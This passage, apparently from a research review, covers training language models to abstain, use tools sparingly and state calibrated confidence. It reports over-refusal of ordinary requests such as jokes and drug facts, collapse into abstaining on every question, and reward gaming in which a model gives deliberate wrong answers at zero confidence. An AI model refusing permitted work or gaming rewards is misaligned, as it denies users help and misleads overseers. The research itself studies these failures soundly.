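The model could have refused more simply because Recall Rewrite added refusals to its training data. To test the effect of the remaining answers, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers. They varied only how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known to the base model.

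| Known claims in the answers | Biographies refused, of 500 | Biography claims supported | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

One model declined 43% of the biographies and another less than 3%, although both were trained on identical refusals. Unknown claims in the training answers probably caused the difference by contradicting what the refusals taught, since copying the frequency of refusals can't explain it. A model can learn when to refuse if it sees refusals where it lacks knowledge and answers where it has it. If half the claims in the answers are also unknown to the model, lacking knowledge no longer predicts a refusal. In trivia experiments by Kang and colleagues, "I don't know" responses that didn't match the model's knowledge also failed to teach it when to abstain.

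This is some of the best evidence that unknown facts in SFT data teach a model to guess, because the researchers changed the facts and held the refusals constant. However, the answers also got shorter, from 16.5 claims to 13.8 and then 12.6, because unknown claims are rarer. The experiment also covers only one model and one small data set.

The model seems to need both training answers free of unknown claims and enough refusals to contrast with them. In another run with the usual filter, cutting the refusal examples from 302 to 100 reduced refusals on biographies from 252 to 66 and the score from 76.4 to 49.7.

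### Refusing the wrong things

The model trained with Recall Rewrite also refused some questions that it should have tried to answer. One test mixed real questions with versions in which a made-up word replaced a noun. The model refused 79% of the altered questions, compared with 51% for the model trained with ordinary SFT. Based on the precision figures that Becker and colleagues report, it also refused about 47% of the real questions, compared with 24% for the ordinary SFT model. Some of those refusals may be justified, since a small model may not know the answer to a real question. But it also refused to describe Lovenox, a common blood thinner, although the ordinary SFT model had made 21 claims about the drug, all of them true.

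On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, which accounts for its entire loss of accuracy there. Most of the 30 asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. The cause was in the training data, where the rewriter had refused requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" Seven of the rewriter's 302 refusals were unjustified, because the filter hadn't removed any claims. One was for a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Code made up 31% of the refusals but only 14% of the answers.

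These mistakes should be fairly easy to fix. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when the filter has removed nothing. Trainers could also check refusals of creative requests by hand, since there are only a few hundred refusals in total.

### Old labels, cost and new subjects

Labels fitted to one model can be badly wrong for another. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Baichuan 2. The share of known questions it refused rose from 43% to 61% with Mistral's labels and 81% with Baichuan's. Part of the increase occurred because both sets of labels contained more "I don't know" responses. Still, a developer who reused an older model's labels for a more knowledgeable one would be making the same kind of mistake, and would train the new model to refuse questions it could answer.

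Training can also make labels outdated by changing the model they describe. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* limits this risk by freezing the original weights, which hold what the model knows, and training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and a separate output for confidence.

Fresh labels aren't very expensive for a data set this small. Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, about 1.3 cents per example, plus the computing for some 400,000 answers from the base model. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $13,000 in fees and require more than 100 million answers. Two-thirds of the fees went on splitting responses into claims and writing questions. Trainers could reuse those claims and questions for the next model, but they would have to repeat the answering, checking and rewriting.

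How well abstention carries over to new subjects depends on the training method. Models tend to keep abstaining, but their judgment about when to abstain carries over less reliably. Yang and colleagues asked about scientific papers published after their model's training data ended. The Absolute model declined 34% of these questions, and the Confidence and Multisample models declined between 80% and 87%. But on an unfamiliar set of ordinary questions, the Multisample model declined 24% of those it used to get right, compared with 16% on trivia. R-Tuning usually helped on new subjects too, but one 7-billion-parameter model ranked its answers worse after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

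### Targets for tool calls

When an agent has tools, its training examples for questions it can't answer from memory should demonstrate a search or a calculation instead of a refusal. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, guided by the source data, to break problems into steps and mark which steps needed a tool. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each choice. The researchers trained five Llama and Mistral models on this data. Tool use fell by an average of 24%, and performance rose by an average of 37% relative to the best alternative.

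But nobody had tested which steps the five models could do unaided. The labels reflect which steps are hard for language models in general, so training on them can teach a model to skip repeated or pointless calls without teaching it about its own limits. This seems to have happened with Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. Its calls fell from 1.93 to 0.88 per problem, but the share of problems on which it used a tool needlessly barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. On easier school mathematics, that share did fall, from 66% to 38%.

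The reduction in searches also held on new questions. On a set about recent and obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B's searches fell from 4.03 to 1.06 per question, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. These questions generally required a search, so the improvement came from searching about once instead of four times, not from deciding when to search.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: right without a tool, right with a tool, wrong without a tool, wrong with a tool. The ranking alone doesn't determine when to call a tool, because that depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a right answer without a tool is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth nothing and the tool never fails. If a right answer with the tool is worth 0.9, the model should answer from memory only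 when its chance of being right is above 0.9. If it is worth 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.6.

According to Sun and colleagues, this method cut tool calls by about half on arithmetic and factual questions. But the tools in those tests returned the correct answer, so the model never had to write a good query or handle a bad result. The ranking also doesn't include abstaining. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know? (2025)* covers abstaining for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. It uses a refusal as the training target when the model's knowledge and the documents together are not enough to answer the question.

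Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of fitting tool demonstrations to a model. They first gave each model the When2Tool training tasks without tools. If the model solved a task, its direct answer became the training target. If it failed, they ran the task again with tools and used the whole attempt as the target, including the tool call and the tool's output. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the probe-based method for comparison.

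| Method | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| SFT, 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.95 |
| SFT, 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| LoRA, 6,000 examples | 89.6% | 0.94 |
| Probe&Prefill, threshold 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.58 |

Accuracy improved slightly, but the model called tools as often as before. With 900 examples, calls fell by 18% for Qwen3-1.7B and rose by 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The six models in the study could do an average of 46% of the tasks without a tool, so there was plenty of room to reduce calls.

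Sun and colleagues conclude that SFT failed to teach the models when a call was necessary, though they caution that other training objectives or settings might do better. Accuracy could also have risen with no change in total calls if a model dropped needless calls on easy tasks and added useful ones on hard tasks, and the comparison doesn't rule this out. Still, if this recipe taught models to avoid needless calls, six times as much data should have reduced the total somewhat.

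The larger reductions in the other two studies don't contradict this result. Qian and colleagues started with models that often called a tool several times per question, and Xu and colleagues used tools that couldn't fail. Neither study shows that SFT teaches a model to recognize which tasks it can do alone when the tools are realistic. The successes with abstention suggest trying DPO on pairs that match each needless call with the model's own correct direct answer. Sun and colleagues' data included examples of answering directly but no examples of calls the model shouldn't have made.

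## Rewarding a model for abstaining

SFT can teach a model to abstain in the right places only if someone has already tested what the model knows. RL makes that test part of the training, because a grader scores the model's own attempts. If the model lacks a fact, most of its invented answers will be wrong and score badly, even if a human demonstrator would have known the answer. Because the scores come from the model's current attempts, they also reflect changes in what it knows during training.

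Goldberg draws on learning theory to argue that a learner who sees only correct examples can settle on a wrong rule if the teacher happens to leave out the example that would expose it. The learner can find the mistake by proposing answers and hearing which are wrong. RL gives a model this feedback when it guesses an unfamiliar birthday, whereas SFT never does.

For this to teach abstention, the grader has to score a wrong answer below "I don't know". Most graders give both the same score.

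### Where guesses come from and why they survive

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining, where they argue that a model that can't tell true statements from plausible errors will also produce such errors. To make this precise, they turn the model into a classifier. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The classifier's test is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors picked at random. For any model,

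share of errors in its output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability of the statements above the cutoff under the model with their total probability in the real text. The 2 appears because true statements make up half of the test.

A person's birthday that never appears in the training text gives a simple example, if we ignore abstention. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned only that birthdays are dates gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right to reject the wrong dates but wrong to reject the true one, which gives it an error rate of 0.5. Because no date is above the cutoff, δ is zero. By the formula, at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's answers will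 be wrong. The actual figure is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it allows the text to include many "I don't know" responses. A model could still avoid mistakes by abstaining where the text would give a date, but its output would then differ from the text, making δ large. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, so later training has to make the model's output match the text somewhat less closely.

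The second stage is that later training, which developers judge mostly by right-or-wrong tests, where a guess can raise the score but not lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

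### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions state the penalty for wrong answers, as some exams for people have done, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. They want the main benchmarks to make this change because they expect a few specialist hallucination tests to have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

The 2026 paper tested the idea on four models with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows each model's average SimpleQA score before and after adding the safeguard.

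| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

These scores imply that the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would therefore score lower with the safeguard on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

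The penalty reverses the ranking even when the question doesn't mention it. Stating the penalty also lets the model adapt to it. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Objections to the argument

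Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any departure from a reference function, so "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the function gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods, which a model can avoid by abstaining, though such a model may not be very useful.

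Kalai and colleagues argue that even better models with search tools won't get everything right, because some questions have no available answer and searches sometimes fail. A right-or-wrong grader still rewards a guess in those cases.

Training on human preferences also encourages guessing, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). People often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and a grader trained on their choices learns to score confident answers higher. A developer could therefore fix every benchmark and still reward guessing during training.

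The weakest part of the argument is the link between benchmarks and the models people use. Kalai and colleagues plausibly say that developers choose data, designs and training methods based on benchmark scores. Their experiment shows which system a leaderboard would favor, but it doesn't show what developers have chosen. They also concede that real users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be.

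### One training step in numbers

A training reward acts on the model more directly than a benchmark does. A common RL method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the average of its group:

1. The model makes several rollouts for the same question.
2. A grader gives each one a reward.
3. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's advantage.
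4. It divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign.
5. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose that two of eight rollouts are right, four are wrong and two abstain. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, for an average of 0.25. A three-valued reward gives 1, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, for an average of −0.25. The advantages before scaling are:

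| Rollouts | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 abstaining | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, abstaining earns the same reward as a wrong guess, and less than guessing does on average, because some guesses are right. The six attempts have an average advantage of 0.08, compared with −0.25 for the abstentions, so the model learns to attempt the question. With the three-valued reward, the average advantage is −0.08 for the attempts and 0.25 for the abstentions.

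The three-valued reward favors abstention only on some questions. If four rollouts had been right and two wrong, the group's average would have been 0.25 and each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.25. In general, abstaining has a positive advantage when the share of right answers among attempted answers is below c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is the same threshold as in Chow's rule, and GRPO applies it to each question without anyone labeling the question as known or unknown.

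### The hallucination tax

If the arithmetic is right, RL with a right-or-wrong reward should weaken a model's existing tendency to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, observed this in four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with PPO, an RL method, and then tested them on unanswerable problems. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterward. The other three models refused 1% or less after training.

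As a remedy, the researchers replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or for writing "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows the effect of replacing 10% of the problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School mathematics right |
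|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. But nobody can answer those questions, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers also measured accuracy only on mathematics, so a model that refuses 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many ordinary ones.

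Their reward also gives a wrong answer and a needless refusal the same score on an answerable problem. Only unanswerable problems encourage the model to refuse, so their share of the data works much like a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, and has a chance p of solving it if it is. When a share u of the problems are unanswerable, refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Refusing is better when p is below u/(1 − u), which is 0.11 if 10% of the problems are unanswerable and 0.43 if 30% are. If half are, the threshold is 1, so the model never earns more by answering.

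This fits the results of training on more unanswerable problems. With half the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of the unanswerable test questions, but its average accuracy on the answerable ones was about 45%, compared with 55% when it trained on no unanswerable problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Mistakes in the data could have contributed to these drops, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

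### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead of the questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using GRPO with the three-valued reward. Another language model graded the answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with a right-or-wrong reward and with two kinds of SFT. One used the correct answers throughout. The other, based on R-Tuning, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" when the model never answered correctly in 256 attempts. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG, in percent, from memory and with retrieved documents.

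| Training | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Documents: right | Documents: wrong | Documents: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| SFT, correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| SFT, R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| RL, right or wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| RL, three-valued | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

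The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic. When the model answered from memory, this reward raised the share of right answers by 2.7 points over the untrained model, but it also raised the share of wrong answers by 12.7 points. The three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 1.4 points and wrong answers by 28.2 points, also relative to the untrained model. It therefore gives better results from memory than the right-or-wrong reward if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

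Training also made the models abstain more on questions from other sources. Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, Llama's wrong answers from memory fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. On school mathematics, the Llama model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3%, although the original model could solve 83% of them.

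The method did worst on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. Both models still gave more wrong answers than right ones there, with and without documents, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Wei and colleagues also looked at CRAG questions that almost every method got wrong. Their model abstained on 84.5% of these, whereas the models trained with ordinary SFT or the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. It may also have learned to spot questions that are hard for any model, since this test selects such questions.

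### Always answering and always abstaining

GRPO trains a model only on differences in reward within a group. If all eight rollouts are wrong, they all score −1, the average is −1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing, however large the penalty. To learn to abstain, it needs at least one abstention in the group, and a model that abstains in 1% of its attempts will produce one in only about 8% of groups.

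Reinforcement learning can reward a model for saying "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. Goldberg anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested starting with some supervised fine-tuning, so that the model abstains often enough to be rewarded for it. Wei and colleagues didn't need this step because their chat models already abstained on some questions.

Gul and colleagues tested a similar remedy for models that stop searching during training. Under their harshest penalty for searching, Qwen2.5-3B stopped searching on one set of multi-step questions and got 10.4% right. When they used SFT before RL, on 1,000 examples with zero to two searches each, the trained model searched 1.6 times per question and got 46.2% right. They had chosen the number of searches at random, without testing what the model knew, and 35% of the examples ended in a wrong answer. The SFT only had to get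 the model to try each option so that RL could then teach it when to use each one.

A model can also learn to abstain on every question. When Gul and colleagues used the three-valued reward and graded by exact match, this happened within 25 training steps on all three of their question sets. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, their model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right.

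A strict grader can push a model into always abstaining by making it look less accurate than it is. If the grader marks 60% of right answers wrong, as exact matching sometimes did in *Inside-Out*, a model that is always right will appear to be right 40% of the time. This is below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so abstaining would have a positive advantage even on questions the model always gets right. Once every rollout in a group abstains, the rewards are all equal and nothing pushes the model back toward answering.

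Weak models are also at greater risk because they get most questions wrong at the start, so most updates favor abstaining. But Wei and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with the language-model grader and retrieved documents, and neither collapsed. The grader probably mattered more than model size.

It may also explain why the two studies disagree about DPO, the method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, DPO was among the best ways to teach abstention and the three-valued reward was the worst. But for DPO they used a language model to decide which questions were answerable, and for RL they used exact match. Wei and colleagues used a language model to grade both, and got an average score (right answers minus wrong ones) of −10.1 for DPO and 25.6 for RL. Repeating DPO with fresh attempts raised its score to 12.6 by the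 third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

### Adjusting the reward

Some researchers have adjusted the reward for abstaining to how hard each question is for the model. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for abstaining, and −1 for anything else, on questions where all 256 earlier attempts had failed. This raised the average score with the right-or-wrong reward from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered it with the three-valued reward from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels marking these questions, which were made before training and not updated as the model changed. GRPO already compares the model's current attempts at each question, so the labels may have added little. *To Answer or to Abstain* uses a finer measure, the success rate of a saved version of the model, but this can also become outdated.

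The size of the penalty is a separate choice, and no single value suits every use. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards for abstaining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each reward for abstaining implies a different threshold for answering. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions, first when each wrong answer loses 1 point and then when it loses 3.

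| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining, but they compared the three models using a penalty of 1 point per mistake, which is the penalty that a reward of 0 trains a model for. With a penalty of 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest, and it is the only one that scores better than always abstaining.

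A developer who knows how people will use a model can choose the reward to match. For a general assistant, the developer could vary the penalty during RL and state it in each prompt, so that a single model learns to be more or less cautious on request. Cheng and colleagues did something similar with stated thresholds in supervised training. The SimpleQA results suggest that current models could get better at this, since they abstained more as the stated penalty rose but still answered too often.

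## Teaching a model to state how sure it is

An agent that abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold withholds partial knowledge that the user could use. Suppose it is 60% sure that a certain bridge opened in 1932. With a penalty of 3 for mistakes, the threshold is 0.75, so the agent says "I don't know". If it had said "1932, but I'm only about 60% sure", the user could have checked that one date. If checking subtracts 0.1 and a confirmed answer is worth 1, the hedged answer is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

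Abstaining is better than hedging when the user can't check the answer and a mistake would do serious harm, or when the model's guess would be useless. A birthday given with 0.3% confidence, for example, is no better than a random date. Hedging does help when the user is another program, which can read the stated confidence and start a search if it is too low.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models, in published guidelines, to express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists this as one way to limit the harm from errors. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, asked Claude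 to admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, which also rules out needless hedging. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a claim about how models behave now.

### Early attempts

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence, such as "61%" or "medium". They measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem and used it as the target confidence for every problem of that type. They couldn't use human expressions of uncertainty as targets because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people. The target could be low even for a correct answer, such as "10 × 10 = 100", because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

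After training on about 10,000 examples of addition and subtraction, the model carried some of its skill at stating confidence over to other kinds of problem, but not reliably. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the model scored 0.22, compared with 0.34 for stating the same well-chosen number every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant number (0.155 against 0.153).

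The next year, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training could damage calibration. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those options were right, but afterward they matched much less well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base version of the open model Mistral 7B and the version trained only with SFT were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. Its explanation is that pretraining and SFT both reward a model for matching the true probabilities, while DPO doesn't.

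These results concern the probabilities behind a model's output, not the confidence it states. But they suggest that a reward that is highest when the confidence is honest could remedy both. Lin and colleagues had already called RL with such a reward the more principled approach, but used SFT because it was easier to run.

### A reward for honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built one into a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

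R = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 0.9, its reward is 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, and the average drops to 0.27. Stating 0.3 also averages 0.27, so understating confidence by 0.3 lowers the average reward as much as overstating it by 0.3.

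In general, if the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, which leaves p². For any given answer, the model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being correct. An answer that is more likely to be correct still gets a higher reward on average. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the average reward from 0.36 to 0.64.

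This reward is closely related to the penalties used to teach abstention. Suppose each user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is above their own threshold τ, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user who acts gains 1 − τ if the answer is right and loses τ if it is wrong. The average result across all users, including those who don't act, is exactly half the RLCR reward. A model that states 0.9 when it should state 0.6 leads users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 to act when they should not. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives rewards from assumed spreads of thresholds in this way, and names the version with an even spread after Brier.

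RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, though. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, the model can earn at most zero for it, while any answer with some chance of being right can earn more on average.

Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Even with that term, replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic score can make a deliberate mistake score higher than an honest attempt. The logarithmic score, log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. A model that states 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake at zero confidence scores 0. The honest attempt scores higher only when the chance of being right is above about 65%.

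Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small experiment, where a model had to predict which of five options would come next after seeing at most five earlier draws. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time, and had a perfect calibration score but zero accuracy. The model trained with the squared gap made real predictions, and 34.4% of them were right.

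### Results of training with these rewards

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs supplied. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. The table gives the model's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The "other questions" come from six datasets that the model didn't train on.

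| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: right | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46, the same as if it had claimed to be 100% sure every time, so its stated confidence was useless. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was still only 0.09, while the error of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward fell only to 0.34 when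 it was asked to write one.

The calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model could also get a low error by stating 62% every time. That would give a Brier score of 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, so a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about seven times in ten. On the unfamiliar questions, the average gap of 21 points makes the model's confidence too unreliable for an agent to use when deciding whether to search. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

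*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score but avoided the problem of deliberate mistakes by fixing the model's answer first and applying the reward only to the confidence it states afterward. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on trivia cut its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with no change in accuracy. A probe on the model's hidden states was about as well calibrated on trivia but did worse on new subjects.

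Even so, the trained model did much worse on questions other than trivia. On medical exam questions, its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but its AUROC reached only 0.66. On common-sense questions, its calibration error didn't improve.

RLCR can improve a model's answers and its stated confidence together, whereas Rewarding Doubt suits developers who want to add confidence estimates without changing the answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) supports separating the two with a proof that a model can learn calibrated confidence without changing what it would answer. But the proof covers only the average confidence on each question. A model that gets a question right in six attempts out of ten could meet that standard by stating 60% every time, even if it couldn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

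*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples several responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target that combines the model's success rate on the question with whether that response was right. It then trains the model on its own responses with these targets filled in as the stated confidences. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a reward based on the squared gap but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models still game such rewards on practical datasets.

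Asking a model for its confidence without training it to state it takes less work, but the number is sensitive to the prompt's wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that prompts with the same meaning can shift the stated confidence enough to change decisions based on a threshold. An agent that searches when its stated confidence is below 70% might search or not depending on how a developer worded the request.

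### What "probably" means

Like most people, a chatbot is more likely to say "I think" or "probably" than to give a percentage. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested whether such words match how consistent a model's answers are. They had another model, Gemini Ultra, estimate how certain each answer would sound to a reader from its wording alone. Then they asked the original model the same question 20 more times and measured the share of new answers that didn't contradict the first. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between these two numbers. If "probably 1961" sounds 70% certain and 12 of the 20 new answers don't contradict it, the score is 0.9.

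The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of consistency counted equally. A model that never hedges then gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they hardly hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but hedging still correlated only weakly with consistency. The models often hedged on answers they gave consistently and sounded certain about answers that kept changing.

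*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on the same measure. That is poor, because a model that attached "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would score 0.75. The average gap between 0.5 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. A rising score could therefore mean only that a model hedges more. *MetaFaith* (2025) also checks whether the more strongly hedged answers are the less consistent ones, a test that a model can't pass by hedging every answer equally.

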